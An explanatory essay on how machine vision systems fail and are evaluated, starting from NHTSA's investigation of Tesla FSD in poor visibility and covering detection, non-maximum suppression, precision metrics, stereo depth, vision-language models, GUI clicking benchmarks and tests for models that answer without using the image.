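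In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened investigation PE24031. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covers about 2.4 million vehicles and four crashes in which the cars had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The agency's first set of questions, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that a car can't clear for itself. A car can deal with ordinary rain by using its wipers, darkness by using its headlights, and some bright lights by changing its cameras' exposure.

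On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes. One crash killed a person, and another injured someone. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

NHTSA also changed its description of the suspected defect, from a failure "to react appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions" in 2024 to a failure of FSD's degradation detection system in 2026. This software is supposed to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced it when the company began dropping radar in mid-2021.

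In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or to alert the driver, until immediately before impact. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the software on June 28, 2024, a day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash to NHTSA. The company later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Affecting a crash can mean less than preventing it, and the update presumably wouldn't have changed the other six. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so NHTSA suspects there were more.

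Tesla's formal position is that the driver remains responsible. NHTSA has noted that the company's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. Tesla also claims to have improved the cameras. It said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare, according to NHTSA's summary of the first phase. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had deployed its update to the detection software or which cars had it.

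On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek guesses that the document shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss, but its contents aren't public, and the title alone is weak evidence.

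Other requests in the letter may be more useful. NHTSA asks for the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which are needed to work out a real distance budget. It asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asks whether Tesla's public statements are accurate, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

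The letter also asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more misses. On the same day, NHTSA closed a separate investigation of 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking because it had found little evidence of a hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". As of early December 2026, public records showed neither a recall nor a closure of the investigation.

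The nine crashes give good reason to doubt the warning software, but they don't show that camera-only cars crash more often in fog than cars with radar. That comparison would require knowing how far each group drove in fog. Outsiders also know little about the individual crashes. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, finds that Tesla blacks out the description of events in 99.9 percent of its crash reports to NHTSA, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) for data on 22 incidents, Tesla argues that disclosure would reveal how its software works and help competitors.

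### Knowing when the camera cannot see

A detector can return the same empty list for an empty road and for a road hidden by fog. The planner needs to tell them apart, so perception should also report how far it can see. Beyond that distance, the right entry in the scene description is "unknown". (Unfamiliar scenes that the camera sees clearly are a separate problem, covered later.)

A system can estimate the distance from lane markings. Suppose equally bright markings stand out from the road by 40 units of brightness at 20 metres and by 22 units at 40 metres. The extra 20 metres of fog cut the difference to 55 percent, so β is ln(40/22)/20, or about 0.03 per metre, and the visibility is about 100 metres. The estimate is wrong if the farther marking is more worn, so the system should compare many markings. It can also look for large white areas, for patches that stay still while the car moves,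 and for vehicles that vanish from one image to the next without leaving the road.

Software can strengthen faint contrast, but it can't recover an object whose light never reached the sensor. A short Chinese news item, 快科技's *超越人眼！特斯拉FSD V15能“看穿”浓雾* (2026), describes a display in the latest FSD version that extracts features from a foggy image and uses AI to generate a fog-free view. A driver who sees this view could easily overestimate what the cameras can detect.

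Once a system has estimated how far it can see, it can choose a speed that lets the car stop within that distance. Handing control to the driver takes longer. If a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take over, the car covers 150 metres at its original speed of 30 metres per second, nearly four times the detection range in the thickest fog in the table. The car therefore has to start slowing down by itself while it warns the driver, preferably before it enters the fog.

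## Turning pixels into labels, positions, sentences and actions

Most current networks that turn images into something a machine can act on have two parts. The backbone turns pixels into features, and a smaller part, the head, turns the features into one kind of output, such as a label, a box or a movement. Engineers often attach several heads to one backbone to save computing time, but the outputs then share the backbone's mistakes. If a box head and a distance head on the same backbone both indicate an empty lane, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate networks.

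### From pixels to features

The older way to compute features is convolution. The network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the value of the pixel under it and adds the results. For example, a three-by-three filter with −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right gives a sum of 0 on an evenly lit wall. Where dark pixels of value 50 on the left meet bright ones of value 200 on the right, the sum is 3 × (200 − 50) = 450, so this filter responds to vertical edges.

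Training sets the filters' weights. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners, and then to combinations of those, such as wheels. Each filter covers only a small neighbourhood, and even ten stacked layers of three-by-three filters cover an area just 21 pixels across. Networks therefore shrink the grid between layers, which lets each cell cover more of the image but discards fine detail.

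Many newer backbones, called vision transformers, cut the image into square patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers. A step called attention then combines information across patches. For each patch, the network computes how relevant every patch is to it and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. The patch's new features are the weighted average of information from all the patches. If one patch shows half a wheel behind a bush, a distant patch that shows the other wheel might get a weight of 0.3, which makes the car easier to recognise.

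The number of pairs of patches grows quickly with image size. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes about 38,000 pairs. An image of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels contains about 47,000 patches, which makes about 2.2 billion pairs. Developers therefore shrink large images first or restrict attention to nearby patches.

Deeper layers describe more of what a thing is. *SOCO* (2026) compares backbones and takes features from four depths of each. All four sets have the same grid of patches, but the deeper ones capture progressively higher-level meaning.

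The choice of backbone matters most for unfamiliar objects. In *WALDO* (2026), a detector must find a particular object in a cluttered scene, given one example picture of it. With the same head, the detector scored 0.196 out of 1 with the SigLIP 2 backbone and 0.446 with DINOv3. Two other backbones did about as well as DINOv3 when the training data included the test objects, but their scores fell by about 0.28 when the objects were new, while DINOv3's fell by less than 0.1.

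### Labels

A classifier gives each class it knows a raw score, which can be any number, and then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the raw score for class i, and n is the number of classes. Suppose a network with three classes processes an image of part of a road and gives "car" a score of 3, "pedestrian" 1 and "sign" 0. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 84 percent for the car, 11 percent for the pedestrian and 4 percent for the sign.

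Suppose the object is instead a fridge that has fallen off a truck. It resembles none of the three classes, so its scores are low, at −2, −4 and −5. Each score is 5 lower than before, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the network also gives the fridge an 84 percent probability of being a car. The probabilities of the three classes always add up to 1, even when the object belongs to none of them.

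A designer can add a class called "other", but that helps only if the training data contain enough kinds of other objects. Many detectors instead compute a separate probability for each class, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The fridge's best score then gives only 12 percent, so the network can reject all three classes. An unfamiliar object may still get a high score, however. The discussion of thresholds covers calibration, which is whether labels given 84 percent are right 84 times in 100.

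Longer lists of classes reduce the problem. COCO, the standard set of test photographs for detectors, has 80 classes, which don't include traffic cones. LVIS relabels the same photographs with 1,203 classes (*Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models*, 2026). "Open-vocabulary" models compare the image's features with those of a written phrase, so a user can search for a "fallen fridge" without retraining the model, but someone still has to think of the phrase.

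### Boxes and the removal of duplicates

A detector outputs a class, a confidence score and four numbers that define a box. It typically examines thousands of positions in the feature grid, and several neighbouring positions fall on the same person, so the raw output contains several boxes per person.

The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression (NMS). The software keeps the box with the highest confidence score and deletes every other box of the same class whose intersection over union (IoU) with it exceeds a limit. It repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains until it has kept or deleted every box, without analyzing the image again.

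This can remove a real person from the output. Suppose a child stands directly in front of an adult. The child's box is 1.1 metres high and 0.4 metres wide, an area of 0.44 square metres. It lies entirely inside the adult's box, which is 1.7 by 0.5 metres, or 0.85 square metres, so their IoU is 0.44/0.85, or 0.52. If the limit is 0.5 and the adult's box has the higher score, the system discards the child's box even though the detector found the child.

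While the adult and child stand together, the car can still brake for the adult. If the child then runs into the road, the system has no record of where the child was a moment earlier.

Raising the limit to 0.7 keeps the child's box, but it also lets through more duplicates, such as a second box around an adult standing alone, shifted 15 centimetres to one side, which has an IoU of 0.54 with the first. *NMS by Representative Region* (Huang, Ge and colleagues, 2020) describes this dilemma and proposes comparing only the visible parts of people, which overlap less than whole bodies do. *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that even with perfect boxes for CrowdHuman, a set of crowded photographs, NMS kept only 95.0 percent of the people.

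The better solution is to train the network not to produce duplicates. The older training scheme treats several candidate boxes near each labelled object as correct, so the network learns to output several. Sun and colleagues treated only one candidate per object as correct and the rest as background. The network still produced duplicates when they chose that candidate by position alone. When they also considered its class score, non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes duplicate boxes after detection, made almost no difference to the results.

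Newer detectors build on this idea. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with two heads trained together. One head learns from several candidates per object, which gives the shared backbone more training signal. The other learns from one candidate per object and produces the output when the detector is used. Such a detector can still miss a half-hidden person, but it has no fixed rule that deletes a person it has found.

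The same paper describes an error that begins in training. Detectors of this family learn to detect an object from the grid points that fall inside its box, and the box of a very small object may contain none. With points 8 pixels apart and the 2,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a football 22 centimetres across can fall between the points when it is more than 55 metres away. The network then learns nothing from that example. YOLO26's training guarantees every small object some candidate points.

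### Counting misses and false alarms

Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are right, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of real objects that it reports, so misses lower it. When a detector merges boxes to remove duplicates, merging too few lowers precision and merging too many lowers recall, as Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2015) illustrate in *A convnet for non-maximum suppression*.

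Suppose a set of images contains four pedestrians and a detector outputs five boxes. The table lists the boxes from the highest confidence score to the lowest. The precision and recall in each row are calculated from that row's box and all the boxes above it.

| Confidence score | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
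| 0.70 | No | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.30 | No | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) condenses the table into one number. Each pedestrian contributes the best precision the detector achieves at the recall that includes that pedestrian, or at any higher recall, and AP is the average of these values. Here the values are 1.00, 1.00, 0.75, and 0 for the pedestrian the detector never finds, so AP is 2.75/4, or 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. If AP is 0.69 for pedestrians and 0.91 for cars, mAP is 0.80, which researchers usually write as 80.

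COCO also averages over ten IoU limits from 0.50 to 0.95. At the strictest limit, a box around a car 1.8 metres wide fails if it is more than about 5 centimetres off to one side. A COCO score of 57 therefore doesn't mean that the detector misses 43 percent of objects.

The maker of YOLO26 reports that its largest model scores 57.5 on the COCO benchmark and takes 11.8 milliseconds per image on a modest graphics processor, while its smallest scores 40.9 and takes 1.7 milliseconds. A car at 30 metres per second travels 35 centimetres in 11.8 milliseconds. A rival design, *RT-DETRv4* (2025), reached 57.0. A half-point difference on COCO is a poor reason to choose one detector over another, especially since *RF-DETR* (2025) warns that developers have tailored designs and training schedules to that benchmark. Open-vocabulary models score somewhat lower when they haven't trained on the test's own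 data. *VL-DINO* (2026), for example, reports 50.0 on COCO and 38.1 on LVIS.

AP would still be 0.69 if the pedestrian the detector never finds were the one closest to the car. AP also covers all thresholds, whereas a working system uses only one. With a threshold of 0.8, this detector would report only two of the four pedestrians.

In COCO, an object is small if it covers fewer than 1,024 pixels (32 by 32). By that standard, an adult seen through the 2,000-pixel lens counts as small beyond about 58 metres. The car in the earlier distance budget needs 79 metres to stop, and an adult that far away covers about 43 by 13 pixels. The score for small objects is therefore more relevant to highway braking than the overall score.

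Models that write their boxes as text usually give no confidence score for each box, so researchers often use F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). In *GroundAnything*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) compare such models using a version of F1 that accounts for overlap. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI launched in September 2026, scores 62.8 on COCO, and their own much smaller GroundAnything-VLM scores 63.7. On VisDrone, a set of drone photographs full of tiny people and vehicles, they score 37.1 and 40.7 respectively. General models can now find objects about as well as specialised detectors on this measure, but tiny objects remain hard for both.

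### Masks and occupancy maps

A box around a truck parked at an angle also contains a lot of empty road. Segmentation avoids this by deciding what each pixel belongs to. In semantic segmentation, all the people in an image share one label, "person". Instance segmentation gives each person a separate outline, or mask.

Fast models build the masks for different objects from shared patterns. In the approach that Jocher and colleagues build on, the network produces a small set of patterns covering the whole image, and a list of weights for each object that sets how much of each pattern to add or subtract. One pattern might be bright wherever there are people, and another wherever there is an object in the right half of the image. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the person on the left. The software then crops the result to the object's box. Jocher and colleagues' model, YOLO26, improves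 on its predecessor by up to 3.7 points of mask AP on COCO.

Masks typically go wrong at their edges. They miss thin parts such as a bicycle's handlebars, and one person's mask can spill onto another person touching them. Some errors that matter for driving barely lower the usual score, IoU. At 40 metres, a road 7 metres wide spans 350 pixels in the 2,000-pixel camera. If the mask extends 20 pixels too far on one side, its IoU along that line is still 350/370, or 0.95, but the system treats 40 centimetres of pavement as road.

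An occupancy map divides the space around the machine into cells and gives each cell a probability that something solid is in it. The fridge from the earlier example can block a cell without belonging to any class. Cells hidden behind a parked van should stay "unknown".

New images update the probabilities. Suppose a cell starts with a 10 percent probability of being full, or odds of 1:9, and each image gives a reading that is four times as likely if the cell is full as if it is empty. The odds become 4:9, 16:9 and 64:9, so after three images the probability is 88 percent. The calculation assumes that every image adds independent evidence. A reflection on a wet road can mislead ten images in a row in the same way, and the map would then assign a probability close to 100 percent to an obstacle that isn't there.

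Cell size is a compromise. A space of 100 by 100 by 4 metres contains 5 million cells if each is 20 centimetres across, but 625,000 if each is 40. Larger cells save memory and computing time, but a chain across a driveway fills so little of each cell it crosses that the network may well classify those cells as empty.

### Distance from two cameras

To fill an occupancy map, a system has to know how far away things are. A network can estimate distance from a single image by relying on familiar sizes and the height of the ground, with the ambiguities described earlier. Two cameras side by side provide a measurement. The same point appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the shift between them, called disparity, is larger for closer objects:

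Z = fB/d

Two parallel cameras give the distance to a point as Z = fB/d, where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and d the disparity in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels, and one 50 metres away has a disparity of 6.

A small error in disparity, Δd, changes the estimated distance by approximately Z²Δd/(fB). If the match is off by half a pixel, the estimate is off by about 0.17 metres at 10 metres and about 4.2 metres at 50 metres. At the 79 metres that the car needs to stop, the error is about 10 metres. Moving the cameras twice as far apart would halve these errors.

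If one camera turns by 0.03 degrees relative to the other, perhaps because its mount warms up, every disparity in the image shifts by about half a pixel. Averaging many points doesn't remove the error, because the disparities all shift in the same direction.

Matching can also fail completely. A plain white trailer has no distinctive points to match, and the posts of a fence look too much alike. If the posts are 10 centimetres apart and 10 metres away, neighbouring posts are 10 pixels apart in the image. Matching a post to its neighbour changes the disparity from 30 pixels to 20 or 40, so the software places the fence at 15 or 7.5 metres.

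### Sentences

A vision-language model usually consists of an image encoder, a projector and a language model, as GroundAnything-VLM does. The encoder computes features for patches of the image. The projector merges each block of two by two patches and converts the result into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the image and the question together and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it scores every entry in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities with softmax and picks an entry, which is added to the input for the next token.

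GroundAnything-VLM reports positions using 1,000 special tokens, one for each coordinate from 0 to 999. An answer takes 46 tokens for a typical COCO photograph and 447 for a densely packed scene. The fastest version of GroundAnything fills in several tokens at once and takes 3.73 milliseconds per token. At that rate, the two answers would take about 0.17 and 1.7 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second would travel about 5 and 50 metres.

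This process loses detail. If the encoder's patches are 14 pixels wide, each merged block covers 28 by 28 pixels, so the adult at 79 metres fills only about a third of the area of two blocks. Shrinking the image first loses more detail. In its tests on high-resolution screenshots, *Bel* (2026) limits the longest side to 1,568 pixels. This shrinks a screenshot 3,840 pixels wide to 41 percent of its width, and a 16-pixel icon to less than 7 pixels.

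In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) traced where small vision-language models lose information about a road scene. They used a driving simulator to make sets of images identical except for one thing, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way an object faced. They ran the images through six models and recorded the internal numbers from every layer. They then trained linear probes on these numbers. Linear probes are simple classifiers that can tell two groups of images apart only if the difference is plainly encoded.

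The probes reliably detected an object's presence from the middle of the encoder to the last layer of the language model. Orientation was much harder to detect, and none of the models encoded it explicitly. Even simple information such as presence weakened quickly as distance increased. In some cases the model gave the wrong answer even though the probes found the right information.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If the information never reaches the last layer, a better encoder or a sharper image may help. If it is there but the model doesn't use it, the problem is in how the model connects images to language. A probe that finds nothing doesn't prove the information is missing, since the model may encode it in a more complicated way. The study covers only models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, because larger ones don't fit on the computers in cars.

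When the image gives weak evidence, a model can rely on patterns learned from text to fill in details. Suppose "school bus" appears with "yellow" nine times as often as with "white" in the training text, and a blurred image favours white by three to one. A model that combined the two sources of evidence correctly would still give "yellow" a probability of 75 percent. Its sentence would be as fluent as one based on a sharp image, so a reader couldn't tell how much of it came from the image. The next section covers experiments on such invented details.

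### Movements

A model that outputs movement works much the same way until the last step. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the brown bar in the top pocket of the lunch bag", and outputs commands for a robot's joints or hand. Some designs write the commands as tokens. Seven numbers can describe one step of a robot hand: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for grip. If the model divides a range of 10 centimetres into 256 values, it can place the hand to within about 0.4 millimetres.

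Perception errors are usually much larger than that. If the camera's mount is tilted by half a degree, an object 80 centimetres away appears 7 millimetres from where it is, which is enough to miss a thin handle. Errors also grow when the object moves, because many models output a short series of movements from each image. If the robot follows one series for half a second while the object moves at 10 centimetres per second, the hand closes 5 centimetres from its target.

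*Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes two models from Google DeepMind. One produces the robot's movements, and the other outputs boxes, points, and the position and angle at which to grasp an object. An engineer can check the grasp point before the robot moves, as with the readable outputs of modular driving systems. The reasoning model that Google DeepMind (2026) released in April can call a separate movement model and then check from the image whether the task has succeeded. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, from July, reports further improvement in these checks. If the model wrongly marks a task as finished, the robot goes on to the next step with the bottle it was meant to pick up still on the floor.

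General-purpose models have also improved at controlling robots, at least in simulation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the new model scored 64.9 percent on the RoboDojo Sim test, compared with 27.6 percent for its predecessor and 29.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic ran the test itself. The models may do worse on real robots, whose cameras can get dirty or come loose.

### Clicks on a screen

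A software agent that operates a computer takes a screenshot, decides what to do and outputs a click as a pair of coordinates. Researchers test the visual part separately by giving a model a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the settings". An answer is right if the click falls inside the box annotators drew around the correct button or link.

The table gives recent results as percentages. ScreenSpot-v2 uses ordinary phone, web and desktop screens, while ScreenSpot-Pro uses high-resolution screens from professional software, with small, crowded controls. *Seg2Click* (2026) reports its own results, and the other figures come from Yu and colleagues.

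| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9 | 93.2 |
| GroundAnything | 95.6 | 76.0 |
| Seg2Click-9B | 94.1 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 81.1 | 55.1 |

The two small models are within four points of GPT-6 Astra on ordinary screens, but the differences are much larger on professional screens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports almost the same result for its model on ScreenSpot-Pro, 92.7 percent, along with 87.3 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

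A model's average accuracy can hide areas of the screen where it performs poorly. *ScreenHaystack* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models by asking them to click on the same icons placed at 1,600 positions on screenshots. Each model had "blind zones" where it did markedly worse. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, had a weak band near the middle of the screen. Shifting real test screenshots so that the target moved into a blind zone lowered accuracy by 17.6 percentage points on average. Shifts that kept the target outside the zones changed accuracy by less than one point.

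Uneven training data are a likely cause. When Li and colleagues removed all training examples from one region of the screen, a model trained on the rest scored 77.4 percent. Adding examples there raised the score to 94.1 percent. Resizing a window can therefore make an agent miss a button it clicked correctly before. The study didn't include the strongest commercial models, so it doesn't show whether they have blind zones too.

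The scoring rule is itself flawed, because it rejects some clicks that work. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) carried out the clicks of three models on two working websites. About one in five of the clicks the rule had rejected on one site, and one in three on the other, did exactly what the instruction asked, often because the page contained a second link to the same place. They estimate that the rule lowers models' scores on ScreenSpot-v2 by 0.2 to 1.8 points. The typical new model beats the previous best of its size by 1.15 points, so many claimed improvements are too small to be good evidence of a better model.

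A whole task requires many clicks. If each click were right 93.2 percent of the time and no mistake could be repaired, an agent would complete 20 clicks without an error only 24 percent of the time. Agents do much better because they take a new screenshot after each action and can correct mistakes. On OSWorld 2.1, which tests complete computer tasks and gives partial credit, Anthropic reports scores of 89.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 79.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

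Results also depend on who runs the test. For the older Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports 83.5 percent on the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, while Google DeepMind lists 76.8 percent. That difference is larger than the gap between some competing models.

Correction works only if the wrong click can be undone. A click on an empty part of the page wastes a second. If "Delete" is next to "Archive" and the site doesn't ask for confirmation, a click 20 pixels to one side can destroy a file, and the new screenshot comes too late to prevent it. ScreenSpot counts each of these errors as one wrong answer.

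## Testing whether a system has understood an image

A system can answer questions about images correctly without using the images. If 5 percent of street photos show someone on a pedestrian crossing, a program that always answers "no" when asked whether anyone is on the crossing is right 95 percent of the time but misses every pedestrian there. A trained model can guess much better than this program by using clues from the wording of a question, the usual look of a scene and the habits of the people who wrote the test. Tests of understanding therefore need to be ones that a good guesser would fail, even if understanding is judged purely by behavior.

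### Five tests for guessing

Each of the tests below changes one thing, or looks inside the model, to find out what an answer depends on.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | Whether the question alone gives the answer away | Whether the model uses the image when it has one |
| Change one relevant detail | Whether the answer depends on that detail | Whether it still does at a greater distance or in worse light |
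| Change only the background | Whether the surroundings sway the answer | Whether the model relies on another shortcut, such as the object's texture |
| Ask in another way | Whether the answer depends on the wording | Whether a stable answer is just a stable guess |
| Probe the internal features | Whether the information reached a given layer | Whether the model uses it |

Testing a model on pairs of images that differ in one relevant detail works particularly well for a machine that acts on images, because its specification already lists pairs of scenes that call for different actions. Testers should count a pair as passed only if the model gets both images right. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both, so it gets half the images right but none of the pairs.

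The wording of a question can greatly affect whether a model answers correctly. Theodoridis and colleagues showed small vision-language models simulated road scenes and asked which of a truck's blinkers was on. One model, Ovis2.5, was right every time when the prompt asked for a single word and listed "left" and "right" as the possible answers. When they asked only the question and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two words, it was right half the time, which is no better than chance. Failure under one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information, and a model that succeeds may still fail when a user phrases the question differently.

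### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Image classifiers can rely more on texture than on shape, contrary to what many researchers once assumed. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) showed this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 96 percent of the time, and those of ResNet-50, a standard network of the day, 22 percent of the time. Ordinary test photos couldn't have revealed this reliance on texture, because cats in them have both the shape and the fur of a cat.

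Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same network on photos repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue. It now classified images by shape 81 percent of the time, so its earlier reliance on texture came largely from the training data.

Later networks are closer to people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) describes a very large vision transformer that chose shape over texture 87 percent of the time. In *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues moved the figure for vision-language models between 49 and 72 percent by changing only the prompt.

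Classifiers can also use backgrounds as shortcuts. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) pasted objects onto other backgrounds. For up to 87.5 percent of the images, they found a background that made a classifier misidentify the object. They searched for the worst background, so the figure overstates the everyday risk. The background can be useful evidence when the object is unclear, since a blurred shape on a road is more likely to be a car than a boat. Relying on it becomes a fault when it outweighs a clear view of the object.

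In the best-known medical case, which concerns pneumonia, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. About 34 percent of the 42,396 images from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of the 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network correctly identified which of these two sources an image came from more than 99.9 percent of the time, partly from the image's corners, where technicians place metal markers.

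In this collection, a program can identify most pneumonia cases just by recognising which hospital an image came from. About 14,500 of the pneumonia images are from Mount Sinai and about 1,350 are from the NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and labelled every Mount Sinai image as pneumonia would therefore find 92 percent of the cases, with false alarms on only 20 percent of the images without pneumonia.

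Researchers often score such systems by the probability that they rank a random image with the disease above a random image without it, counting ties as half. The program scores 0.86 by this measure. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on both hospitals scored 0.93 on new images from those hospitals, but 0.82 on images from the third. Much of its apparent skill could have come from recognising which hospital an image came from.

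### Answering without the image

By 2026, a model could do well on a chest X-ray test without seeing the X-rays. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without giving them the images. They call a confident description of a missing image a mirage, to distinguish it from a hallucination, which is a detail that a model invents about an image it does have.

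Asadi and colleagues sent 200 questions from 20 fields, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with no image attached. On average, the models described the missing image more than 60 percent of the time. With the extra instructions that testers commonly add, most did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing scans, 200 times for each of five kinds of scan. Many of the answers were serious conditions such as melanoma or a heart attack. In a clinic, a failed upload could lead to an urgent false alarm.

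They then ran four models on six standard tests with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average, but this figure includes lucky guesses. One of the tests has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 70 percent on it with images could keep about 71 percent of that accuracy by guessing at random. The results also differ between models. Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy on three of the tests, based on the number of questions it got right without images.

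Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, which can't take images, on half a million questions and answers from ReXVQA, the largest set of visual questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared. It also beat radiologists, who hadn't trained on the test's questions, by more than 10 percentage points on average. The experiment shows that a model can learn to answer the questions without seeing the X-rays, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays. It doesn't show that the other models ignored the images.

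To find questions that a model can answer from the text alone, test designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories under that instruction than when it got the same questions with no mention of a missing image. This method will therefore miss some questions that models can answer from the text.

Asadi and colleagues instead removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. A microscopy test shrank from 1,042 questions to 240, and GPT-5.1's score on it fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent. The cleaned score is misleadingly low, since it is below the 20 percent expected from random guessing among five options. Three models guessing at random would remove about 49 percent of the questions (1 − 0.8³). The remaining questions tend to have wording that suggests a wrong answer. The cleaned test can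 help rank the three models, as Asadi and colleagues intend, but it doesn't measure how well they interpret images.

#### Why training allows it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the training objective. Training lowers a model's loss, which is a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. They compare the best model that ignores images with the best model overall:

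L(ignores images) − L(best) = I(A; V | Q)

The information that an image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known is written I(A; V | Q). It is small when the questions alone make the answers predictable, and training then does little to make a model use the image. Suppose the answer to a certain question is "yes" in 95 percent of the training examples. A model that ignores the image and gives "yes" a probability of 95 percent has an average loss of 0.29 bits. Using the image perfectly could reduce the loss by at most 0.29 bits, compared with a whole bit for a question whose answers are evenly split between yes and no. Training also usually includes no missing or mismatched images, so it doesn't penalise confident answers in those cases.

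Ahmed and colleagues paired each training question with its proper image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. For the last three, the right response was to decline. Across ten models, the rate of mirages on black and wrong images fell from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent.

The retrained models no longer described black images. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray, which a hospital filing mistake would also produce. People find these cases hard to judge too, and two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 of them. Retraining also led one model to refuse between 3.5 and 25 percent of valid images, depending on the random starting point.

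A separate check can lower the mirage rate without retraining the model. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57 to 75 percent in 14 models. Its method uses a second network to compare the question with the image before releasing the answer. Together with other checks, this cut the rate to between 5.9 and 7.2 percent.

Testing whether a model ignored an image it did receive is harder. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares the model's answers with and without the image, but treats the result only as a proxy. If a model answers "red" both times, it may have guessed both times, or it may have guessed without the image and read the color from the image when it had one.

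### Not seeing and not using what is seen

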